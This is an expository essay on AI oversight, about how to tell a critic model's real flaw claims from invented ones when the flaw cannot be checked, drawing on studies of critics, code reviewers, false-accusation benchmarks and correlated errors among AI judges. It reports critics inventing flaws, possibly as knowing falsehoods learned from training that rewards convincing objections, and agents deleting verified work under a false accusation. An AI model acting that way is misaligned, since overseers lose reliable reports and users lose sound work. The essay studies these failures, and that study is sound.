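# Telling real flaws from invented ones when the flaw itself cannot be checked

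## Why can an invented flaw look exactly like a real one?

In research on AI oversight, a critic is an AI model that people ask to find flaws in a piece of work, such as a computer program, a summary or a technical argument. Its flaw claims are statements that a particular flaw exists in the work. People use critics for work they cannot fully judge themselves, because it is too long or requires knowledge they lack. Critics sometimes report flaws that do not exist. An invented flaw mostly wastes time when a person can check the work for it, but it is a more serious problem when checking cannot show whether the flaw is real.

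Suppose a team has written a technical argument several hundred pages long, and much depends on its conclusion. A critic reports that step 212 relies on an unstated assumption that two sources of error are independent, and that the assumption is false. The team's specialists examine the step. Some think the independence follows from a definition a hundred pages earlier, others disagree, and nobody else knows the material well enough to judge. The team cannot make a direct check, meaning an examination of the work that establishes whether the flaw is there, but it must still decide whether to rebuild everything after step 212.

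### How critics came to help human judges

Much of language model training relies on people rating the model's answers. If the raters cannot spot a bad answer, the model may learn to produce answers that look good but are wrong. To address this, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, proposed giving the raters a second model that points out flaws. They acknowledged assuming that judging a critique is easier than judging the work, just as verifying a bug is easier than finding one, but this assumption fails for step 212.

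Saunders and colleagues trained models on human critiques of short summaries, each written to answer a question about a passage. Labelers who saw model-written critiques alongside a summary found about 50% more flaws than labelers who worked alone. But the researchers recognized that labelers who read many critiques might accept some bad ones, and that the count could not distinguish a valid critique of a poor summary from a misleading critique of a sound one. So they had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw and record what it was. Labelers who saw critiques found the recorded flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who worked alone.

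The writers of those summaries also judged the other critiques that labelers had submitted. They considered 71% valid when the labeler had help from a model and 73% when the labeler had none. More than a quarter of the critiques failed in both conditions, so people working alone also reported flaws that were not there, or were at least disputable. The experiment still worked because somebody had planted a flaw and knew where it was without relying on the critiques.

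Two years later, OpenAI based a model's training on the same technique. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into ChatGPT's code and described it as if they had just caught it in review. OpenAI asked them to favor bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three tries. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings and used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank well.

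One reason for planting bugs was that contractors may be unable to check a critique's obscure claims. The data supported this concern, since contractors agreed with one another less when comparing critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse in automated evaluations. These results don't establish whether skill at finding planted flaws carries over to flaws that nobody can check.

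OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring bugs. The research paper's abstract gives the same figure for a comparison with critiques written by humans. Trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques partly because it invented fewer problems than ChatGPT did, but McAleese and colleagues called the absolute rate of invented problems "still quite high."

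They also found that the more claims a critique made, the more likely it was both to catch a given bug and to include a spurious one. Models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. OpenAI could adjust this tradeoff with a search procedure that generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the best predicted ranking plus a bonus for each passage it flagged. A larger bonus produced more thorough critiques but also more invented flaws, and the researchers did not know which setting was best. Contractors working with CriticGPT struck a better balance than CriticGPT alone because they often deleted its comments, but they could check those comments directly, since the code snippets were short enough to read.

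Results are harder to interpret when no bug has been planted. McAleese and colleagues ran their critic over ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer concluded that the critic had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second annotator rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time. Much of the gap probably comes from real flaws that the first annotator missed. But nobody had an independent record of what was wrong with these answers, so the 24% also includes any cases where an invented flaw persuaded the reviewer. OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing an invented flaw.

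### What reviewers could tell apart in 2026

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten recent models to see whether the problem has shrunk as models have improved since CriticGPT. Each model wrote code for requests drawn from the histories of open-source Python projects. Tests from the projects' own developers, hidden from the models, determined whether the code was correct. For each model, the researchers collected 109 wrong implementations and matched each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model.

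All ten models then reviewed all of this code without knowing who had written it, for a total of 21,800 reviews. A reviewer could write and run its own tests before it returned accept, reject or abstain. In the table, a reviewer tells a pair apart when it rejects the wrong implementation and accepts its correct twin.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
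| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | 3.7% |

Seven of the reviewers accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, while the three OpenAI models rejected 41–58% of the correct code. No reviewer told the correct code from the wrong code in more than 19% of the pairs.

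GPT-6 Astra rejected 58% of the correct implementations and at most 60% of the wrong ones, so its rejections were almost no evidence that the code was wrong. Its figures imply that it gave both twins the same verdict in roughly five pairs out of six. Its verdicts therefore depended mostly on something the twins shared, such as the request or the author's style. Authorship evidently played a part. The strict reviewers rejected 14–34% of their own correct code and 45–61% of everyone else's, although nobody had told them which code was their own. Running tests did not help much. Nearly all of the reviewers' test suites ran and exercised the code, and restricting the analysis to reviews with such a suite changed no rate by more than two points.

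A rejection is only a proxy for an invented flaw, because these reviewers returned a verdict and did not have to name a fault. A strict reviewer may also sometimes have rejected "correct" code over a real defect that the developers' tests do not cover. The wrong implementations were hard cases too, since an agent had submitted each one as finished. With those reservations, the experiment is a warning about critics in general. These capable models had code they could run, which nobody can do with step 212, and they still rejected right and wrong work at nearly the same rate.

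### What an invented flaw costs

If acting on a false report did no harm, a team could investigate every claim and lose only time. Cuadron and Gupta found that it rarely did harm in one setting. They rejected correct submissions at random, telling GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra only that verification had failed, and about 98% of the needless repair rounds left the code working.

Agents do worse when the accusation is specific and they cannot settle whether it is true. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAVE-BENCH, a set of 365 tasks in which an AI agent has verifiably correct work and then receives a false accusation against it. The agent's workspace contains the reasons the work is the way it is, but the facts that would refute the accusation are in an outside system. In one task, a manager blames an approved security certificate for a fault. No replacement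 exists, and removing the certificate would leave a website without encrypted connections. The right response is to leave the certificate in place and ask its provider about the fault.

Across 14 models, the share of runs in which agents damaged the correct work ranged from 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.06% (MiniMax-M2.7). GPT-5.6 did so in 48% of runs. In the certificate task, it acknowledged the constraints and deleted the certificate anyway. This pattern was common among the stronger models. In more than half of the runs where Claude Opus 5 did damage, it had first recovered and cited the evidence in favor of the work.

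GPT-5.6 appears in both studies, which makes the contrast striking, but the settings differ. CAVE-BENCH accusations come from people, files and project notes, never from an AI critic, and they often come with pressure from an authority. The relevant similarity to the claim about step 212 is that the recipient has no local way to check whether the accusation is true.

Mao and colleagues also tried telling agents not to undo verified work without new evidence that could be independently checked. The share of damaging runs, pooled over two models, fell from 42% to 13%. But when nobody can check an accusation, following this rule amounts to ignoring it. The rule looks good in CAVE-BENCH partly because every accusation there is false. A team that applied it to step 212 would avoid acting on invented flaws, but would also leave in place every real flaw that can't be checked.

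Invented flaws are a burden even when they can be checked directly, as in open-source security. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool installed in billions of devices. According to his *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), about 20% of the security reports reaching the project in mid-2025 were AI-generated junk, and only about 5% of all reports that year had proved to be genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) later wrote in *ignore the slop* that made-up reports had practically vanished since the spring and that AI-assisted reports were now typically accurate, though far too long.

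In November 2026 the project received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from a scanning service run by Anthropic. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers initially judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs, and one to be completely wrong. The wrong report had the problem backwards, and its recommended change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned of. So 41 of the 45 reports pointed at something real, a far better record than the BOBA reviewers might suggest, but the maintainers needed days of work to identify those 41.

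### Three ways to invent a flaw

If the critic is wrong about step 212 and the two sources of error really are independent, it could have come to report that they are not in three ways. These differ in what the critic believes, where belief means only that the model internally represents something as true or false and that this representation shapes its other answers.

The report may be a sincere error. The critic may have misread a definition from a hundred pages earlier, concluded that independence fails, and reported what it believed. Human reporters often do the same. In slides on junk security reports from early 2026, Stenberg noted that many of the people who send them think they have a case.

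It may instead be a guess. Long technical arguments often hide an assumption of independence, so a critic asked for flaws may name that one without having decided whether it applies. The request itself can produce guesses. Saunders and colleagues forced their model to write a critique even when the summary was perfect, and used separate scores to estimate whether there was anything to criticize and whether the critique was good. In CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop*, Grant Bourzikas, chief security officer of the internet company Cloudflare, described the same bias in security tools, which he said tend to give users what they ask for even when it is not there.

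Or it may be a knowing falsehood, in which the critic represents the errors as independent but reports that they are not. A critic whose training rewarded it for convincing objections would have a reason to do this. People do it for money. When curl ended its cash rewards for reported vulnerabilities in January 2026, the project blamed the incentive to make up problems "in bad faith," in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. For models the evidence is less direct. Mao and colleagues cite work by Manav Pandey which found that a model can register a user's claim as false and still agree with it, but that is different from inventing a false claim.

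The team reading the report sees none of this. In all three cases the report names step 212, states the assumption, explains why independence fails and traces the consequences for later steps. A critic that had found a real flaw would write the same thing. A language model can supply all of these details whether or not the flaw exists, because they only describe it. The claim about step 212 is supported only by more prose, whereas a report of a software bug can include a program that triggers the bug, which the team can run to check.

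Wording sometimes shows that a critic is guessing. Bourzikas complained of findings full of speculation and qualifiers, and McAleese and colleagues found more invented flaws in longer critiques. These cues are unreliable because a critic's style can change without its accuracy changing. In May 2026 curl received an AI-written report that listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities," but after hours of work the security team accepted only one, as Stenberg recounted in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Training may make the cues even less reliable. If human raters mark down the invented flaws they recognize, a critic can improve its score either by inventing fewer flaws or by inventing ones the raters don't recognize. When the raters cannot check the work, their ratings do not favor the first approach.

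The differences between the three kinds therefore lie in the critic, and they matter to anyone trying to detect invented flaws by studying it. A method that caught every lie would catch the knowing falsehoods about step 212 but miss the sincere error, because a critic that misread the definition isn't lying.

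## What must an indirect signal do, and where does its information come from?

A team that cannot examine the flaw can still use indirect signals, which are evidence about a flaw claim that comes from critics. The team can ask other critics about step 212, rephrase the question for the same critic, ask the critic how confident it is, or record its internal activity as it answers. An indirect signal helps only if it differs between real and invented flaws and someone knows by how much.

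### How much a signal is worth

A signal's likelihood ratio is how many times as often the signal appears with real flaws as with invented ones. To turn this ratio into the probability that a claimed flaw is real, a team also needs the base rate, which is the share of all flaw claims that are real.

Suppose critics have made 1,000 flaw claims, and 300 of them are real. A signal flags 80% of the real claims and 40% of the invented ones, so its likelihood ratio is 2. It flags 240 real claims and 280 invented ones, so the probability that a flagged claim is real is 240/520, or about 46%. A team that acted on every flagged claim would be wrong more often than right, even though the signal catches 80% of the real flaws. The absence of a flag is more informative, since only 60 of the 480 unflagged claims are real.

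The calculation is shorter in odds. The odds that a claimed flaw is real start at 3 to 7, and a signal with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises them to 6 to 7. Raising them to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, would take a ratio of 21, which a signal would have if it fired on 84% of real flaws and 4% of invented ones. Five signals with a ratio of 2 would also be enough, but only if each still had that ratio when the team already knew the others.

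How much a signal tells us about a report depends on how common real flaws are among the reports. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, reviewed ways to assess medical tests when no definitive test exists. They noted that the chance that a positive result is correct depends on how common the disease is, even if the test's error rates stay fixed. In curl's case, the base rate also depends on what counts as a real flaw. By the maintainers' initial count, five of the 45 reports from Anthropic's scanning service described vulnerabilities, but 41 described some real defect. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the probability that a flagged report describes a vulnerability from 11% to 20%, and the probability that it describes any real defect from 91% to 95%.

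If 30% of reported flaws are real, a signal that appears for 80% of real flaws and 80% of invented ones leaves the probability that a flaw is real at 30%. GPT-6 Astra's rejections were almost this uninformative in Cuadron and Gupta's code review experiment. It rejected 59.6% of wrong code and 58.4% of correct code, a ratio of at most 1.02. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 23% of wrong code and 7.8% of correct code, so its ratio could be as high as 2.9, which would raise a 30% probability to 56%. Ranking the two reviewers only by how much wrong code they rejected would wrongly put GPT-6 Astra first.

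In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman applied the same arithmetic to a novice who hears a second expert agree with the first. His extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so their agreement is no further evidence that he is right. The same is true of a follower who agrees only 40% of the time, if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector." Coady, in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's broader principle that opinions without any independence should never count more than once. The result for equal rates follows from probability theory alone, so it doesn't depend on that principle.

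Calculating any of these ratios requires knowing which claims are real. Cuadron and Gupta had the developers' hidden tests. Nothing similar exists for claims like the one about step 212, so nobody can count how often a signal fires on the real ones. Up to a point, a team can estimate the rates from the critics' verdicts alone.

### What three critics reveal without an answer key

Suppose three critics judge the same long list of flaw claims. A critic's verdict, *v*, is +1 if it judges the flaw real and −1 otherwise. The unknown truth, *Y*, is +1 if the flaw is real and −1 otherwise. The three critics are right with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, and each is equally accurate on real and unreal flaws. Their errors are independent given the truth, so for a claim of either kind, a mistake by one critic doesn't change the probability of a mistake by another.

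Multiplying the first critic's verdict by the truth gives +1 when the critic is right and −1 when it is wrong, so the average of *v*₁*Y* is *a* − (1 − *a*), or 2*a* − 1. Nobody can observe this average without knowing *Y*. But *Y*² is always 1, so the product of two verdicts, *v*₁*v*₂, equals (*v*₁*Y*)(*v*₂*Y*). Since the errors are independent, the average of this product is the product of the two averages:

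average of *v*₁*v*₂ = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1)

The left side can be calculated from the verdicts alone. Three critics form three pairs, which gives three equations for the three unknown accuracies. Multiplying the averages for the two pairs that include the first critic, then dividing by the average for the remaining pair, gives (2*a* − 1)². *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this solution in a fast method for labeling training data.

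If all three averages are 0.36, meaning that each pair agrees on 68% of the claims, then (2*a* − 1)² is 0.36 and 2*a* − 1 is either 0.6 or −0.6. So either every critic is right 80% of the time or every critic is wrong 80% of the time. The verdicts cannot show which, because reversing the truth of every claim turns one case into the other without changing any verdict. Adding claims would only make the estimate of 0.36 more precise, and adding critics would leave the same ambiguity.

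Both solutions assume that the critics respond to the truth. Suppose instead that they all respond to a misleading cue, such as whether a claim mentions an unstated assumption. Each critic's verdict matches the cue 80% of the time, and the critics deviate from it independently. The cue then replaces *Y* in the derivation, and the average product is again 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

The table sets out three situations that produce identical verdicts. In each, every critic calls 38% of the claims real, and every pair of critics agrees on 68% of them. The cue in the last row is present in 30% of the claims and is unrelated to whether they are real.

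| What the critics follow | Claims that are real | Real flaws called real | Invented flaws called real | Likelihood ratio of a "real" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 30% | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| The opposite of the truth | 70% | 20% | 80% | 0.25 |
| An unrelated cue | Any share | 38% | 38% | 1 |

A team that knew that fewer than half of the claims were real could rule out the second row but not the third, where even a unanimous vote is worthless. The problem is not limited to groups of three critics. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) proves that unlabeled verdicts are not enough to determine how often two models share a consistent mistake.

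Statistical methods can sometimes detect a misleading cue that only some of the critics follow. In *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) studied classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories, when some of them form a "cartel" that predicts a different target from the truth. The answers of two cartel members vary together according to their accuracy about that target, by the same formula that links two honest classifiers through their accuracy about the truth. A mixed panel therefore produces two overlapping patterns, and the method gives most weight to the stronger one. In simulations it still predicted almost perfectly when a fifth of the classifiers belonged to the cartel, but it failed when the cartel grew too large. The method assumes that honest classifiers dominate and that most of them beat chance. If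 every critic follows the same misleading cue, there is only one pattern, and the method cannot distinguish it from agreement about the truth.

Work on AI judges has to make a similar assumption. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models judges that share influences unrelated to quality, such as a preference for longer answers. Its method reduced error by up to 26.8% on public benchmarks without needing the correct answers, but it still needs a final step to decide which of the influences it finds is quality. By default, one version picks the influence that accounts for the most shared variation, and the paper suggests using a small set of human ratings where that choice may be wrong. The default is reasonable where judges respond mainly to quality, but nobody knows whether critics do so when they assess flaws that people cannot check.

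### Dawid and Skene's method

The classical way to estimate accuracy without an answer key comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimated how often individual observers made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the true entries. In one example, five anesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale.

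Their model gives each patient an unknown true category and estimates how common each category is. For each rater, it also estimates the probability of every possible rating for patients in each true category. It is more flexible than the derivation above because a rater may be better at recognizing fit patients than unfit ones. Like the derivation, it assumes that the raters' errors are independent given the patient's true category.

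The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts with a guess at the truth, often the majority vote. It calculates how often each rater would have erred if that guess were right, then uses those error rates to revise the guess, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing. Parisi and colleagues point out that the result can be poor if the first guess was bad.

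For yes-or-no verdicts on a single population, the method needs at least three raters unless there is further information. Three raters have six error rates, and the base rate brings the number of unknowns to seven. Their votes can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. Two raters give only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

Walter and Irwig illustrated the method with chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists had each examined every X-ray for thickening of the lining around the lungs. Walter and Irwig used only the pattern of these verdicts to estimate that 5.4% of the men had the condition, and that the radiologists missed 24–36% of the cases and wrongly reported thickening in 1–3.5% of the other men.

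The same verdicts fit equally well with an alternative in which 94.6% of the men had thickening, and the radiologists reported it in 1–3.5% of the men who had it and roughly 64–77% of those who did not. This alternative is absurd because radiologists' training makes them better than chance at reading X-rays, but that knowledge does not come from the 1,692 sets of verdicts.

The independence assumption is harder to defend. Walter and Irwig warned that clinicians with similar training are likely to misclassify the same patients. They then agree more often than independent raters would, so the method underestimates their error rates. Torrance (1994) found that it also overestimates the error rates of any independent rater on the panel, so a lone dissenter who is right can look like the worst judge. Torrance considered the method most dangerous when the condition is rare and false positives are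 common. A team whose critics mostly invent flaws is in the same situation. AI judges violate the assumption too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that three leading models from different companies all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

Researchers who use the method today supply the missing information in different ways. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) starts the algorithm from error tables in which raters are nearly always right, to keep the search close to that solution. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combines the verdicts of only two AI classifiers and anchors the calculation with 400 human labels.

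### Where a link to truth can come from

Every indirect signal needs some such link to truth that comes from outside the unlabeled claims. Physicists face a similar problem when a new instrument shows something they cannot observe any other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) lists strategies for handling it, and several have close counterparts for critics.

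A signal's most direct link to the truth is a set of labels for other claims that somebody could check. Physicists can test a new spectrometer by checking that it reproduces hydrogen's known spectrum, and a team can test a signal on planted bugs or on old reports that maintainers have settled. A few labels may help more than many additional opinions. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied AI judges that were too ready to approve feedback on 366 high-school Python programs. They used a small set of human labels to model this bias, which reduced the maximum error to 1.2%, about half that of the best ensemble of 14 models.

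A team without labels can instead assume something about how errors arise, such as that they are independent or that accuracy is better than chance. The philosopher Ian Hacking defended microscopes this way. Several kinds of microscope show the same pattern of dots in cells, and he argued that it would be a preposterous coincidence if entirely different physical processes had produced the same false image. The argument requires the instruments to have different sources of error. Showing that critics do would take more evidence than the fact that different companies built them.

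A belief about what the model learned in training can also connect a signal to the truth. For example, if training rewarded accurate statements, a critic's stated confidence or internal activity may track the truth. Physicists trust electron microscopes partly because a well-supported theory explains how they work. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a language model learns in training, and beliefs about it are especially doubtful when the raters who trained the model could not check the work.

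Finally, the team may be able to make a partial check, which tests one consequence or component of a flaw claim without settling the whole claim. If the two sources of error in step 212 depend on each other, the dependence might show up in a simplified version of the calculation that the team can run. Microscopists do something similar when they inject fluid into a cell and watch for the change they expect. Logic alone can sometimes provide a partial check. If a critic accepts both that the errors are independent and that they are not, one of its answers must be wrong, as Gorbett and colleagues observe of contradictory answers in general, but the contradiction does not show which one.

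### Does calibration count as checking?

If a signal depends on labels, it is debatable whether the team has avoided verification or only moved it. On the strict view, any use of labels reintroduces verification. The best argument for this view resembles what the sociologist Harry Collins called the experimenters' regress, in which scientists consider a result correct if it comes from a good instrument, but consider an instrument good if it gives correct results. Collins argued that calibrating an instrument on a substitute signal gives no independent reason to trust the instrument.

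His main example was the physicist Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, which six other experiments failed to find. Nobody had ever observed such a wave, so nobody could test Weber's detector on a known one. A team testing critics can use checkable flaws instead, but it has to assume that uncheckable flaws resemble them in the relevant way. A defender of the strict view can say that the signal deserves trust only because of the earlier checks and this assumption. This also matters in practice, because a team that can no longer check any new claims can't tell if its signal has stopped working.

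On the lenient view, only checking the claim at hand counts as verification. Someone who calibrated a thermometer in ice water and boiling water can later trust it in a liquid whose temperature they can't measure any other way, and taking that reading does not repeat the calibration. If any past use of known answers counted as verification, nearly every measurement would be verification, and the word would no longer distinguish checking a claim from having evidence about it.

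The physicist Allan Franklin defends calibration against Collins on similar grounds. In the dispute over gravitational waves, Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their own detectors and successfully detected the pulses, while Weber's analysis missed such pulses. Franklin concludes that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he also considers the case unusual, because the calibration signal is clearly adequate in most experiments.

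The lenient view makes better sense of the word "verification," but the thermometer is a favorable example. A thermometer calibrated in ice water and boiling water is normally used between those two temperatures, and the same physics applies throughout that range. Uncheckable flaws may fall outside the range of the cases used for calibration. Whether a signal still works for them is a factual question, so a definition of verification can't settle it.

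Two questions can therefore test any proposed signal on either view. The first is how much more often the signal appears with real flaws than with invented ones when somebody knows which are which. This ratio may differ for sincere errors, guesses and knowing falsehoods, and an average over all three could hide the fact that the signal misses one of them completely. The second question is what outside link justifies expecting the same ratio where nobody knows the answer. If the link is a set of labels, the strict view classes the signal as verification at one remove, while the lenient view accepts it if the ratio carries over. If nobody can name a link, the signal fails on both views, because the data would look the same if the critics were following a misleading cue.

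## What does it show when several critics report the same flaw?

Agreement among critics is the easiest indirect evidence of a flaw to collect. The team can give its technical argument to nine critics, keep them from seeing one another's answers, and count how many report that step 212 relies on a false assumption. Even if all nine do, the team can conclude that the flaw almost certainly exists only if the critics had little reason to agree apart from the flaw itself.

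### What Condorcet's theorem requires

The classical argument for trusting a crowd comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who in 1785 analyzed majority votes on questions with one right answer and one wrong one. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents it, assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that learning one voter is right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If each critic is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three and 90% in a group of nine.

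The reports of good critics should be correlated, because good critics tend to report real flaws, so one report makes a second more likely. The independence assumption allows for this correlation. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) explain in *Independent Opinions?* that the usual form of the theorem needs independence only given the truth. Dawid and Skene's method makes the same assumption. Dietrich and Spiekermann show that it holds if the critics do not influence one another and the truth is the only common cause of their opinions.

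Keeping the critics apart ensures only the first of these conditions. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine jurors who never speak to each other but who all think better of the defendant on sunny days. These jurors' errors are correlated because the weather affects them all. *Jury Theorems* lists more ordinary common causes, including shared evidence, concepts and methods. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that the most recent common cause of jurors' votes is often the evidence they all saw, not the defendant's guilt or innocence.

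The nine critics are in the same position as the jurors. None of them directly observes whether the assumption in step 212 holds. They all read the same document, so a badly worded definition a hundred pages earlier could mislead all nine.

Dietrich and Spiekermann also proved a version of the theorem that allows for misleading circumstances. Suppose three-quarters of flaw claims are easy, and each critic judges them correctly 80% of the time. The rest are misleading, and each critic judges them correctly only 20% of the time. A single critic then judges 65% of all claims correctly, and a majority of nine judges about 74% correctly. Adding more critics can't raise this above 75%, because the majority in a large group is almost always wrong about the misleading claims.

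If misleading claims outnumber easy ones, adding critics makes the majority less reliable. Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the assumption that easy problems are more common by pointing out that voters who noticed they were often wrong could reverse their opinions. That defense depends on feedback, but nobody finds out whether claims like the one about step 212 are right, so a critic that is usually wrong about them would have no way to notice.

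### How many votes nine critics are worth

In the earlier example, 30% of flaw claims were real, and a signal with a likelihood ratio of 2 raised that probability to 46%. Nine independent reports with the same ratio would multiply the odds by 2⁹, or 512, and raise the probability from 30% to 99.5%. If the nine reports together carried only as much information as two independent ones, they would multiply the odds by 4 and raise the probability to 63%. This is only an illustration, since a correlation between errors doesn't convert exactly into a likelihood ratio, but it shows how much the team's conclusion depends on the number of independent votes.

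In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated that number for nine AI judges released by seven companies in 2024 or 2025. The judges included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

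Kohli marked each judge right or wrong on every item and calculated the error correlation for each of the 36 pairs of judges. A formula from survey statistics turns the average correlation, *r*, into an effective number of votes for *k* judges:

effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), and as one vote if they always err together (*r* = 1). The measured average was 0.391, which gives 9/4.13, or 2.18 votes. The formula also sets a ceiling of 1/*r*, so at this correlation a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6 votes.

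The table gives the results for this test and three others. In two of the others, the judges also answer questions about relationships between sentences, and in the last they choose the better of two answers. The "if independent" column gives the results of Kohli's simulation of how the majority would have done if each judge had kept its own error rates but erred independently of the rest.

| Test | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
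|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel never clearly beat its best member, although identifying that member requires labels. Unanimity was still informative, since in the main test the judges were right on 90.9% of the items on which all nine agreed and on 63.1% of the rest. But they were wrong on 9.1% of their unanimous items, whereas independent judges would have been unanimously wrong roughly 0.02% of the time.

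Asking the judges to reason before they answered made the problem slightly worse, reducing the panel to 1.94 effective votes. Other ways of counting the votes didn't help much. Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates each judge's error rates without an answer key, scored 70.7% on the main test, below a simple majority vote. Across all four tests, the stable methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even when Kohli let them use the correct answers to set their weights.

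Human annotators did better, with ten labels carrying as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the test. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the majority of the same annotators defined the correct answer, so a misconception that most of them held would not count as an error. That can't explain the judges' poor result, because they had even fewer effective votes on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

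The result shows that nine models from seven companies can count for far fewer than nine independent votes. But all of these tests had known answers and a short list of options. Kohli cautions that the correlation may differ in open-ended work such as code review, so 2.2 is not an estimate for critics reading a long technical argument.

### Do better models make more independent critics?

More capable critics should make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be more alike. Two studies from 2025 found this pattern. In one of them, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues examined the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

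On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even after accounting for company and architecture.

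Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure and also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They calculated how often two models agreed, subtracted the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divided by the largest excess possible. A score of 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show, and 1 means perfect agreement. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same band.

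Errors in the answer keys could explain part of this trend, because two strong models that agree on the right answer would both be marked wrong. The models are also old now. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* later found strong overlap among three leading models, which fits the trend.

Similarity also affects how models judge work. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. After controlling for accuracy, all nine gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model's 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). If a judge marks a good answer wrong because it would have answered differently, it has in effect invented a flaw, and several judges with similar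 habits could invent the same one.

The nine critics' agreement on step 212 rules out coincidence, since critics who each picked one step at random from several hundred would almost never pick the same one. But the agreement could still have a common cause. If all nine have learned that long technical arguments often hide an assumption of independence, they may all look for one and stop at the same step. In Kim and colleagues' data, extra options made matching errors less common, but the matches exceeded chance by a larger factor. Agreement is also much less specific if the team shows the critics the claim and asks whether it is right, since the critics then have only two options.

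### When two models accept the same false claim

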